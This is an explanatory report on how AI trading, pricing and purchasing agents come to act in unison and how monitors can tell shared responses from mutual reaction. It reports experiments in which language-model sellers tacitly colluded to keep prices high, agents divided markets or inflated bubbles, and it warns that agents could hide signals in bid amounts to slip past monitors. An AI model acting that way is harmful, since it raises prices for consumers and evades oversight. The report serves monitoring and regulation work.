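Ross and colleagues found that more capable models act more alike, but Hashemi and colleagues found that they herd less. With a sorted list of songs, a model's rank on a general capability index correlated at −0.85 with its rank for divergence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far.

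These findings are compatible because a model that judges evidence well has less need to rely on others' choices, but is also more likely to reach the same judgment as other good models. Replacing weak models with strong ones could therefore reduce copying while making agents respond more alike to news. This is an inference, since nobody has yet measured both effects on the same set of models.

The type of AI also matters. Anand and colleagues ran their fund experiment with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. All thirty Q-learning programs acted together, withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was higher. When the researchers added a risk that the fund would default, the programs often withdrew even when staying was clearly better, because they had learned from a few total losses during training to avoid staying. The language-model agents instead calculated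 the expected payoff, and the risk of default barely affected them.

Some shared faults appear only under unusual conditions. When Hansen and Lee reversed the usual convention by using red for a good hint and green for a bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was unaffected. If thousands of agents had run on the older model, they would all have made the same mistake at once, and tests using the usual colors would not have revealed the fault.

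### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, is building a test called *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated financial market alongside managers that follow fixed rules.

The project aims to find out what makes agents' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the effects, and which interventions change the agents' behavior. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report. It listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

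The comparison with rule-based managers would fill a gap left by Ross and colleagues, who compared AI traders with traders who acted at random. Random traders are easy to beat on accuracy but very hard to match on independence. Funds and brokers already use a lot of conventional software, some of which also acts in unison, as it did in August 2007. A central bank needs to know whether language models would reduce this problem or make it worse.

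### Private prompts, tools and data

Live agents have private instructions and data, which could make them more or less alike than they were in the laboratory. Suppose a test finds a residual correlation of 0.48. If each firm's own prompt and data add independent variation as large as the models' own residual variation, the correlation falls to 0.24. By the formula for the effective number, even a very large population would then be equivalent to about four independent agents. If all the firms instead subscribe to one news feed that adds the same amount of variation, shared by all the agents, the correlation rises to 0.74 and the population would be equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent agents.

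Agents with different prompts may act less independently than one would expect. Hashemi and colleagues gave their agents different ages, countries and favorite kinds of music, but the agents still herded. Hansen and Lee found that assigned personalities made almost no difference. But Anand and colleagues reduced withdrawals just by describing the same choice without mentioning funds or money. It is hard to predict which differences between two firms' prompts will matter.

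Tools could also make agents either more or less likely to act alike. An agent that can search the web might check a false headline against the company's own announcements and decide not to sell. But if most agents use the same search service, they may all find the same article repeating the rumor. Firms also apply stop-losses and position limits outside the model, so a test of the model alone can't show whether these rules would all take effect at once.

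In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, all the agents started with similar portfolios and reached their cash or inventory limits at similar times, which the researchers identify as the main source of shared behavior across models in the simulation. Real investors start from different positions, so the simulation probably overstates the danger in this respect. However, the simulated market maker kept quoting prices with the same narrow spread throughout, whereas buyers mostly disappeared in the 2010 Flash Crash. This difference probably makes the simulation look safer than a real market.

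A firm can get closer to live conditions by testing its agent with the actual prompt, tools and data feeds, and by repeating the test after every model update. It could also run many copies together and check whether giving them separate information makes their decisions more varied. But it can't include other firms' prompts and feeds, because those firms keep them secret. It also doesn't know how much money the other agents control, so it can't tell how much a given correlation would matter.

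## Telling a shared response to news from agents reacting to one another

When live agents act together, a monitor has to find out why, because a rush caused by news alone ends once the agents have responded, while one in which agents react to one another can grow. The two also need different remedies. If a false report of a port closure set off the forty purchasing agents, a prompt correction may be enough. But if the agents are already reacting to the effects of one another's orders, the correction may come too late. Somebody then has to interrupt the loop, perhaps by having the supplier hold its quoted delivery time steady for a day.

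### The reflection problem

Watching a group's behavior alone doesn't show whether its members influence each other. Manski (1991) named this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A group's average behavior reflects what its members do, so the two move together whether or not the average influences anyone.

A simple version of his model shows why. Suppose each agent's extra order depends on the group's average extra order and on the delay in the news:

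extra order = β × (group's average extra order) + γ × (weeks of delay)

Here β measures how strongly agents react to one another, and γ how strongly they react to the news. Averaging over the group and solving gives:

average extra order = γ / (1 − β) × (weeks of delay)

Suppose a monitor finds that agents order 8 extra units for each week of delay. The agents may be ignoring one another (β = 0, γ = 8), or mutual reaction may account for half of the rise (β = 0.5, γ = 4) or three quarters of it (β = 0.75, γ = 2). All three explanations fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind won't help distinguish them.

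Differences between agents can help tell the two apart. Suppose agents also order more when their own warehouses run low, and one group has lower stocks than another. If a well-stocked agent in the low-stock group orders more than an equally well-stocked agent in the other group, it may be responding to its neighbors. But the monitor must already know which agents watch which, since Manski shows that behavior alone can't reveal this. It must also assume that the groups don't differ in other, unrecorded ways.

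Manski lists two other sources of evidence: controlled experiments and people's own statements about why they acted. Experiments are easier with software than with people, because a tester can copy an agent and rerun it with one input changed. An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may leave out what caused the decision.

### Removing the effect of known signals

A monitor can apply the residual-correlation test to live agents by subtracting their usual responses to public signals. The method assumes that the list of signals is complete. If half the agents subscribe to a newsletter that isn't on the list, their shared response to it will look like mutual influence.

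The monitor should subtract only the agents' responses to signals they can't change, such as the port closure. The agents can change the supplier's quoted delivery time, so subtracting their responses to it would also remove the effect they have on each other through that quote.

Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, matched sudden price moves in 300 New York-listed stocks with five years of Bloomberg headlines. They counted a burst of jumps as news-driven if it began between one minute before and four minutes after a headline, or run of headlines, about the company. The headlines didn't cover general economic news, so they dropped bursts that overlapped with jumps in more than 30 other stocks. Of the 106,680 bursts left, only 1,073 were news-driven, partly because most major company news comes out when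 the market is closed.

Excluding market-wide bursts made sense in a study of individual companies, but people monitoring agents for synchronized behavior can't exclude them, because these are the events they most need to explain. They also can't assume that agents caused the other 99 percent of bursts by reacting to one another, since the researchers acknowledge that some may have followed news missing from their database.

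Volatility began rising up to 75 minutes before jumps without news, but barely rose before news-driven jumps. It also faded faster after news-driven jumps. In the researchers' fitted curves, the extra volatility 50 minutes after a news-driven jump was about a fifth of its level at 5 minutes, compared with two fifths for other jumps.

Individual bursts are harder to classify. Given one burst of each kind, a model that used only their shapes would identify the news-driven one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The model also requires data on how the burst faded, so it is more useful for investigating a burst afterward than for deciding whether to stop the agents during one.

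### Checking who moves first

Suppose agent B usually sells three seconds after agent A. B may be copying A, or both may be responding to the same headline, with A taking two seconds and B taking five. In both cases, correlating A's sales with B's at various delays would show a peak at three seconds. B selling after A is evidence that A influenced B only if we assume that both agents receive the same signals at the same time and respond equally fast.

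Suppose agent A usually sells two seconds after a headline, and agent B sells three seconds after A. B could be reacting to the headline or to A, and days when A is unusually slow can show which. If A takes six seconds one morning and B still sells five seconds after the headline, before A does, B is following the headline. If B waits until nine seconds after the headline, it is probably following A.

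Trades that A makes for private reasons offer another check. If A sells because its owner needs cash, and B still sells three seconds later, a shared headline can't explain why both sold. This assumes that A's reason was private, but a general rise in interest rates might make both owners need cash on the same day.

### Shifting one agent's record in time

Before looking for influence, a monitor should check how often two agents would act at the same time anyway. It can shift one agent's record forward by one day, so that its Monday orders line up with the other's Tuesday orders. The shift preserves their daily routines but breaks any link between particular decisions.

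Suppose two purchasing agents each order with probability 0.15 in working hours and 0.05 in an equal number of hours at night. Over 84 days they would share about 20 ordering hours if each agent's orders were spread evenly around the clock, but their common routine raises this to about 25. If the real records show 45 shared hours, and none of the 83 possible whole-day shifts produces that many, the routine is a poor explanation. (Records moved past the last day wrap around to the first.)

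The test assumes that the agents' routine is similar from day to day. If they order mostly on Mondays, the monitor should shift the record by whole weeks, which leaves only 11 shifts to compare. Even if the test detects synchronization, it can't distinguish copying from a shared response to news, because shifting the record disrupts both.

### Using outages and staggered changes

An accident that cuts some agents off from the news comes closest to a controlled experiment. Suppose 200 trading agents rely on one news feed, and a fault disconnects 100 of them just before a bad headline. The disconnected agents can still see prices. In a normal minute, 10 percent of each group would sell.

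| | Normal | After the headline | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected agents | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| Disconnected agents | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The disconnected agents never saw the headline, so their 15-point rise in selling must be a reaction to the others' selling. The average rise across both groups is 30 points, so β in Manski's model is 15/30, or 0.5. The connected agents had the same 15-point reaction, and the other 30 points of their rise were a direct response to the news. Without the fault, selling would have risen by 30/(1 − 0.5) = 60 points, half from the headline and half from agents reacting to one another.

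This calculation assumes that the disconnected agents didn't get the news another way, such as through a web search, and that the fault hit a typical set of agents. If it affected only the cheapest version of the feed, the disconnected agents might belong mostly to small investors who trade differently. The estimate for a market with no outage could also be far off if agents don't respond in proportion to the average.

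A company can also create such differences deliberately. Delaying market news for randomly chosen customers would be unfair to them, but a model provider can release an update to randomly chosen deployers one day and to the rest the next. If only the updated agents change their behavior, the model caused the change. If the others also change before they receive the update, they are probably reacting to the updated agents. In a laboratory, the tester can also hide what other agents are doing, as Ezaki and colleagues did by removing the counts of server requests.

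### Self-exciting event models

When a monitor has only the times of orders or price changes, it can fit a Hawkes process, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

rate of events now = μ + φ(time since event 1) + φ(time since event 2) + …

The constant μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The function φ is the extra rate that a past event still contributes, and it fades with time. The area under φ is the branching ratio, *n*, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

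If news causes 100 orders and *n* is 0.5, those orders trigger 50 more, which trigger 25, and so on, for a total of 200. As with the feedback gain, the total is the outside disturbance divided by 1 − *n*. The share of events triggered by earlier ones is *n*, here one half.

Unlike the feedback gain, the branching ratio *n* in the simplest Hawkes models does not depend on the size or direction of events. A purchase that triggers a sale raises *n* as much as a sale that triggers another sale.

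Researchers usually have a computer search for the values that make the recorded times most likely. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) offers a shortcut that needs only the number of events in each of many equal periods:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

If events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the variance of their counts equals the mean, so *n* is 0. If the mean count is 20 and the variance is 80, *n* is 0.5.

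#### Have markets become more self-driven?

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted a Hawkes model to price changes in E-mini futures, where the Flash Crash began. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that each event's influence faded quickly. The branching ratio rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 to 2010. They concluded that more than 70 percent of price changes by then came from earlier ones, and linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading.

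The study also compared two sharp market falls in 2010. On 27 April, when a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, the branching ratio stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, during the Flash Crash, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. We would expect this difference if the ratio can distinguish a response to news from a market reacting to itself, but the comparison covers only two days.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the long-term rise in the branching ratio. When they allowed each event's influence to fade much more slowly and used two-month periods, the ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. In their view, traders had always reacted to one another about as much but had become faster, so more of their reactions fell inside a 30-minute window. To test this, they simulated markets in which the ratio was always 1 and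 only the speed of reaction changed. Filimonov and Sornette's method, applied to these simulations, wrongly gave a ratio below 1 that rose year by year.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that the long periods had misled their critics. If events are independent but their rate changes occasionally, a Hawkes model can give a branching ratio near 1 when the true value is 0.

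The shortcut formula can make a common cause look like mutual reaction. Suppose agents order independently, at an average of 10 orders an hour in quiet hours and 30 in busy ones, with equal numbers of each. Hourly orders then have a mean of 20 and a variance of 120, of which 20 comes from chance and 100 from the changing rate. The formula gives an *n* of 0.59, so a monitor might conclude that most orders were reactions to other orders, although none were.

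One remedy is to let the background rate μ vary over time, as *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) does for Japanese stock index futures. But if μ can follow every burst of activity, the model will attribute agents' reactions to one another to outside events. Whoever runs the monitor still has to decide how quickly news can plausibly change, because the event times alone can't determine this.

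Both sides agree that fast reactions increased, but they dispute the total, which depends heavily on the window and the assumed memory. A monitor can reasonably compare today's branching ratio with last month's if it calculates both the same way, but a ratio of 0.8 doesn't prove that agents caused 80 percent of the activity.

### Why different models may still herd

Using a variety of models is a common recommendation for preventing synchronized behavior. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) argues that investment funds' forecasting mistakes offset one another when the funds use different models but add up when they use the same one. In its theory, the size of swings in the funds' combined response grows with the square root of the models' similarity, measured from 0 to 1, so raising similarity from 0.2 to 0.8 doubles the swings.

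In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that variety among agents is not enough when they watch the same crowd. In their model, the harm each agent causes is its own part plus a fraction λ of the average harm caused by the other agents. The population's average harm is then the average of the agents' own parts divided by 1 − λ.

In this example, the agents share no model, prompt or tool. Each agent's own contribution to the harm is independent of the others' and averages 0.15. The weight each agent gives to the others' behavior, λ, is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress. Average harm is 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.17 in calm conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under stress. It more than doubles because every agent gives the others more weight at the same time. Adding more agents, or more kinds of model, doesn't reduce the jump.

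The result depends on λ rising under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture and no experiment has tested. They suggest testing this by repeating Hansen and Lee's trading game with less time to decide or with conflicting hints. The agents' own parts must also lean in one direction. If half the agents had their own reasons to buy and half to sell, the average would be close to zero, leaving almost nothing to multiply. This limitation seems serious in ordinary trading but less so in a panic, when most agents have some reason to sell.

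This model also has a common cause, the stress that reaches everyone at once, and their reactions to one another amplify it. The two papers are compatible because variety can cancel out the models' separate mistakes without removing a shared tendency to follow the crowd.

Nagaraj and Lee also simulated splitting the agents into groups that respond only to their own members. They measured how far the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes exceeded the overall average. The excess was 0.121 with one group, 0.023 with 16, and 0.011 with 64. But these reductions require each group to face stress independently, which would not happen in a market-wide panic.

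Manski concludes that population totals can't show whether agents are responding to a hidden shared cause or to one another. One recommended test is to deliberately vary which agents can contact each other.

### When trading agents learn to coordinate

Agents can also react to one another in a way that benefits them all. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. A trader who uses this information to buy heavily pushes the price up and reveals the information. The group earns more if everyone trades cautiously, but each trader can gain by buying a little more than the rest. The simulated traders learned by trial and error to hold back, without any agreement or communication, and earned more than they would have under competition.

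The traders learned to trade cautiously in two ways, which Goldstein (2026) labeled "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity" in slides for a European Central Bank forum. In the "intelligent" version, traders learn to treat an unusual price as a sign that somebody has traded too aggressively, and they respond by trading aggressively themselves. The threat of this response keeps everyone cautious. In the "stupid" version, which appears when random trading makes prices very noisy, a trader tries an aggressive trade, gets a bad result by chance and gives up on that strategy too soon. The traders all end up cautious because they share the same flaw in how they learn.

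The "intelligent" traders are cautious because they react to one another, while the "stupid" ones are cautious because they share a learning flaw, yet both groups may look the same from outside. A tester with access to the simulation could force one trader to buy aggressively for a few rounds. If the others retaliate and later return to caution, they are watching prices for signs of defection. If they carry on as before, the shared flaw is the more likely explanation.

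Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper rules out agreement and intent. The objection is fair and may matter to a court, but it doesn't affect the simulated profits or the test for whether the traders respond to one another.

A later paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies agents that plan ahead in a market with investors who buy whatever is rising. The agents buy aggressively together, which draws in these trend followers and inflates a bubble. They then sell together, causing what Goldstein's slides describe as a crash-like reversal. One obstacle to this plan is that the agents no longer have an incentive to stick to it once the bubble is large.

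Both papers describe model markets, so they show that such coordination is possible but not how common it is. To an outside observer, a planned bubble could easily look like ordinary herding. Profits may help distinguish the two, because agents that coordinate should sell near the top to trend followers, while agents that merely follow the crowd should often be among the buyers. Agents could also sell near the top once by luck, so a monitor would need to see the pattern in several episodes.

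### Patterns, causes and tests

| Pattern | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coincide at the same hours every day | Daily routine, or linked decisions | Shift one record by whole days or weeks |
| A burst right after a headline | Response to the news alone, or news amplified by mutual reaction | See whether agents without the feed also act |
| Activity builds up without known news | Mutual reaction, or a signal missing from the records | See whether one agent's purely private trade sets off others |
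| One agent always acts shortly after another | Copying, or a slower response to the same signal | Compare days when the usual leader is late |
| Agents on one model change together after an update | The new model, or reaction to other updated agents | Release the update to randomly chosen deployers first |
| Agents on different models move together only under stress | Greater attention to the crowd, or a larger common shock | In a simulation, hide other agents' actions from a random half |
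| Rival traders all stay cautious and earn high profits | Fear of retaliation, or a shared learning flaw | In a simulation, force one to trade aggressively |
| Agents buy together, then sell together | Planned coordination, or herding | Check over several episodes whether the same agents sell to trend followers near the top |

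## Detecting unison in pricing and purchasing

Sellers of petrol, apartments or electronic components don't trade on a shared exchange, so a monitor has no common order book to watch for thinning before trouble starts. Prices and orders also change more slowly than on an exchange. A petrol station may change its price several times a day, a landlord when a lease ends, and a factory may reorder once a week. This gives people more time to react but leaves the monitor with little data. With weekly orders, collecting the 1,600 periods needed to detect a correlation of 0.05 between two agents would take about 31 years.

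Anyone can collect posted prices, but not purchase orders, so researchers know much more about unison in pricing than in purchasing.

### Finding pricing software from the prices it sets

Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The aim was to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the same data let a station's software track rivals' prices constantly.

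Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, list the four habits they examined:

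- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each habit, the researchers tested every week as a possible turning point and picked the week with the sharpest difference between before and after. Because a break in one habit could just mean a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two habits broke within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

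The researchers couldn't check these labels against a vendor's customer list, and the choice of habits affects the count. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used three habits instead of four and flagged about 30 percent of stations. The method needs data from before a station adopted the software, so it can't identify a station that has used it since opening.

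Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help pay for the software, and its decision shouldn't depend on circumstances at one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by roughly 15 percent.

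The average combines markets with very different results. Stations with no local rival gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. This is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, lone adopters and stations with no rivals should have gained too.

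Where all the local stations had adopted pricing programs, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. When rivals match cuts immediately, cutting prices wins few customers, so stations have little reason to do it. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

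Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any station brand or software firm. They also don't know whether neighboring stations used the same program. If the stations did, one vendor may have been coordinating its customers; otherwise, separate programs may have learned to avoid competing. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software, since prices alone don't show which program set them.

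### Language models as sellers

Language-model sellers can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them compete over many rounds. After each round, each agent received both prices and its own sales. The agents were instructed to maximize long-term profit, with no suggestion to cooperate or retaliate. They weren't told how demand depended on price or that their rival was also a computer, and they couldn't exchange messages. They still quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, where neither seller could gain by changing only its own price.

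A small change in the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned.

The agents' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound a session and replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A monitor could therefore learn something useful from reading such reasoning, but sellers have little incentive to share it.

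The main findings also held when the two firms used different pricing agents and when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In August 2026 they reported similar results in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up pricing near cost in such a market. Language-model agents that set a new price every round, using the full record of past prices, kept prices high. Agents that updated their strategy only every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved toward the competitive price when they faced each other. An auditor who checks only the model and its prompt could therefore approve a system that will keep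 prices high.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed differently configured agents, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Prices in such a market change often and differ between sellers, so a monitor that only checks for identical or unchanging prices would miss this pattern. It would need to compare average prices with costs.

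In an earlier experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several goods divided the market between them. To detect this, a monitor would have to record which goods each agent sells, as well as the prices.

### RealPage, one adviser to many landlords

Prices can also move together because competitors take advice from the same source, as alleged in the case over RealPage, the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The department also alleged that built-in rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

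A monitor with only rent data would struggle to establish this, because rents in a city also rise together when jobs are plentiful. Comparing users of the software with other landlords in the same city would help. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metro areas, WSOC-TV reported, which would leave plenty of others for comparison. But if those other landlords raised their rents because the users had, the comparison would understate the software's effect. The government's case relied heavily on how data flowed through the software, which a monitor can't observe in rents.

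The case has mostly ended in settlements. A judge approved the Justice Department's agreement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. With narrow exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

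One term directly removes a shared cause of synchronized pricing. When a building has too little rental history, RealPage may fill the gap with data from elsewhere, but it can't use the same substitute data for competing owners in the same metro area.

In October 2026, another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies that settled deny the allegations, and the court did not rule on them, so there is still no court finding on whether the software raised rents. Some government cases continued after RealPage's own settlement. The department filed a *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against one landlord, Willow Bridge, in July, and North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the RealPage deal.

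Setting similar prices is not by itself illegal in the US. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) notes that courts often look for additional evidence, such as a firm acting against its own interest. For example, a firm might choose a less accurate pricing algorithm because its predictions match a rival's. To notice this, a monitor would need to know which alternatives the firm had tested.

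### Do ten sellers follow costs or each other?

Suppose a monitor collects hourly prices from the websites of ten heating oil sellers. Five buy from terminal A and five from terminal B, and both terminals publish their prices. Whenever both terminals raise prices by 10 cents, the ten sellers raise theirs by an average of 9 cents within a day. The sellers seem to pass on their costs and ignore each other.

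Then a pump failure raises the price at terminal A alone.

| | Change in cost | Change in price a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Five sellers supplied by A | +10 cents | +7 cents |
| Five sellers supplied by B | 0 | +2 cents |

The sellers supplied by B had no cost increase to pass on, so their 2-cent rise is probably a reaction to the others. The same simple model as in the reflection problem shows how strong the reaction is:

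price change = β × (average price change of all ten) + γ × (own cost change)

The average price change is 4.5 cents. For the sellers supplied by B, 2 = β × 4.5, so β is 0.44. For those supplied by A, 7 = 2 + γ × 10, so γ is 0.5. If costs rose by 10 cents for everyone, the model predicts an average price rise of 5/(1 − 0.44), or 9 cents, which matches what the monitor recorded before. Of those 9 cents, 5 are a direct response to costs and 4 come from sellers reacting to one another.

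The result assumes that nothing else affected the sellers supplied by B. If a cold spell caused the pump failure, that assumption is wrong, because the cold also raised demand for heating oil everywhere. One episode is also too little evidence. If these five sellers' average price often drifts by about 3 cents a day for unrelated reasons, the monitor needs around nine such episodes before a 2-cent effect equals two standard errors.

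Next, the monitor can check whether sellers respond differently to price cuts and rises. It takes 100 occasions when one seller cut its price while costs were flat and no other seller had changed its price for six hours. On average, 3.6 of the other nine sellers cut their prices within three hours, compared with 0.5 in similar periods when no seller had cut first. After 100 comparable price rises, only 0.5 sellers followed on average. This resembles the pattern at the German petrol stations where all the local rivals had adopted the software.

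Ordinary competitors also match a rival's price cuts, so matching is a reason to check margins. If margins stay flat and similar to those in comparable towns, the sellers are probably just competing. If margins climb for months with no change in costs, the matching may be discouraging sellers from cutting prices. In Germany the rise took about a year to appear, so a monitor with twelve weeks of prices would have missed it.

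High margins don't prove that sellers have learned to collude. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, shows that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when firms compete. A seller that updates its price once a day has little reason to undercut a rival whose software will match the cut within minutes.

Hourly prices can't show who moved first if one seller cuts its price at 10:05 and another matches it at 10:15. Germany's real-time reports avoid this problem.

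### Screens for rigged bids

When firms bid for a contract, the buyer receives every bid and can check them for signs of collusion. In bid-rigging, the bidders agree in advance who will win, and the others submit high "cover" bids to make the contest look real. Competition authorities use statistical tests called screens to decide which tenders deserve an investigation.

One common screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Colluding firms' bids are often unusually close together because they don't reflect each firm's real costs. Another screen divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. A large value suggests that the losers kept a safe distance from the chosen winner. Here are three invented tenders with five bids each, in thousands of dollars:

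| | Bids | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firms | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 8.0% | 0.5 |
| Cartel with cover bids | 110, 118, 119, 120, 121 | 3.7% | 6.2 |
| Agents on one model | 108, 109, 110, 111, 112 | 1.4% | 0.8 |

The agents in the last row have made no agreement, but they arrive at similar estimates because they use the same model and public cost data. The first screen flags them more strongly than the cartel. The second doesn't flag them, because none of them is leaving room for a chosen winner. An authority that used only the first screen could waste a lot of time on firms that had merely bought the same software.

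A buyer relying on the gap ratio could also miss inflated bids. Agents that have learned from experience to keep bids high don't need cover bids, so their gap ratio could look normal. To detect this, the buyer would have to compare the bids with its own estimate of the cost.

Other screens need data from many tenders. Investigators look for firms that take turns winning, firms that never compete in each other's regions, and losers who later receive subcontracts from the winner. They can also measure the correlation that remains between firms' bids after accounting for known cost factors, such as distance to a building site. A shared model would raise this correlation just as an agreement to collude would, so the agents' records are the best way to tell the two apart.

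Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms look for sequences of bids that reinforce one another. They also warn that agents could hide signals in the amounts or timing of their bids. A platform that rounds bids to the nearest hundred dollars before storing them would erase any signal in the final digits.

Buyers' agents can also push prices down by bidding alike. Assad and colleagues cite research by Decarolis and Rovigatti on online advertising auctions, where advertisers increasingly hired the same bidding intermediaries. Sharing intermediaries lowered the prices advertisers paid and reduced the revenue of the platform selling the space.

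### How orders swell along a supply chain

A small change in what customers buy can cause large swings in orders at the far end of a supply chain. This is called the bullwhip effect, because a small movement of the hand makes the tip of a whip swing widely.

Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each replace what they sold that week and keep stock equal to twice that week's sales. Customers had been buying 100 units a week and now buy 110.

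| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

In week 2 the shop replaces the 110 units it sold and adds 20 to bring its stock from 200 to 220. The wholesaler takes this order of 130 as the new normal, so it orders 130 plus 60 more for its own stock. The factory does the same. A 10 percent rise in sales has become a 270 percent rise in production, and a week later the factory has so much stock that it makes nothing.

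Forecasts that change more slowly reduce the problem. If the shop based its stock on average sales over ten weeks, it would order 112 units in week 2 instead of 130. A purchasing agent that revises its forecast after every sale could therefore make the swings worse, even though each forecast uses the latest data.

A firm can measure its own contribution, using only its own data, by dividing the variance of the orders it places by the variance of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 means the firm is amplifying the swings. If the shop's weekly sales vary independently around a steady average, its two-week rule gives a ratio of 13, so the standard deviation of its orders is about 3.6 times that of its sales.

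The more synchronized the buyers are, the more these swings affect the supplier. Suppose forty shops follow the two-week rule and each shop's sales typically vary by 10 percent, so its orders vary by about 36 percent. If the shops' sales rise and fall independently, most of the variation cancels out and the supplier's total orders vary by less than 6 percent. If a shared trend drives all forty, the total varies by the full 36 percent. Each shop's agent may react just as strongly in both cases, so only the supplier, which receives all the orders, can see the difference.

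Shortages make orders even harder to interpret. A buyer that expects to receive only half of what it asks for may order twice as much, or place the same order with three suppliers and cancel the other two when the first delivers. Orders then greatly exceed what customers need. A supplier can look for inflated orders by comparing each customer's orders with its past use and watching for a rise in cancellations. A group of suppliers could find duplicate orders by comparing records, but competition law limits what they may share.

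### A scenario of agents switching supplier together

Consumers' agents could also cause price cycles by shopping around. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe a market such as energy or insurance, with a few large sellers and many consumers whose agents look for the best deal. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The seller responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller. That seller then raises its price too, and the customers keep moving from one seller to another.

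This scenario is hypothetical, and the report gives no example of it. It depends on sellers raising prices when demand surges and on customers being able to leave quickly. Fixed-term contracts and slow switching procedures would weaken the cycle or stop it.

Customers all moving in the same direction would be the warning sign. On an ordinary day, 3,000 customers might switch among three energy suppliers, with each supplier gaining and losing about 1,000, so the net movement is close to zero. If 60,000 customers switch in one day and all go to the same supplier, the net movement equals the total. A monitor could track the ratio of net movement to total switches, which runs from 0 to 1, along with the total itself.

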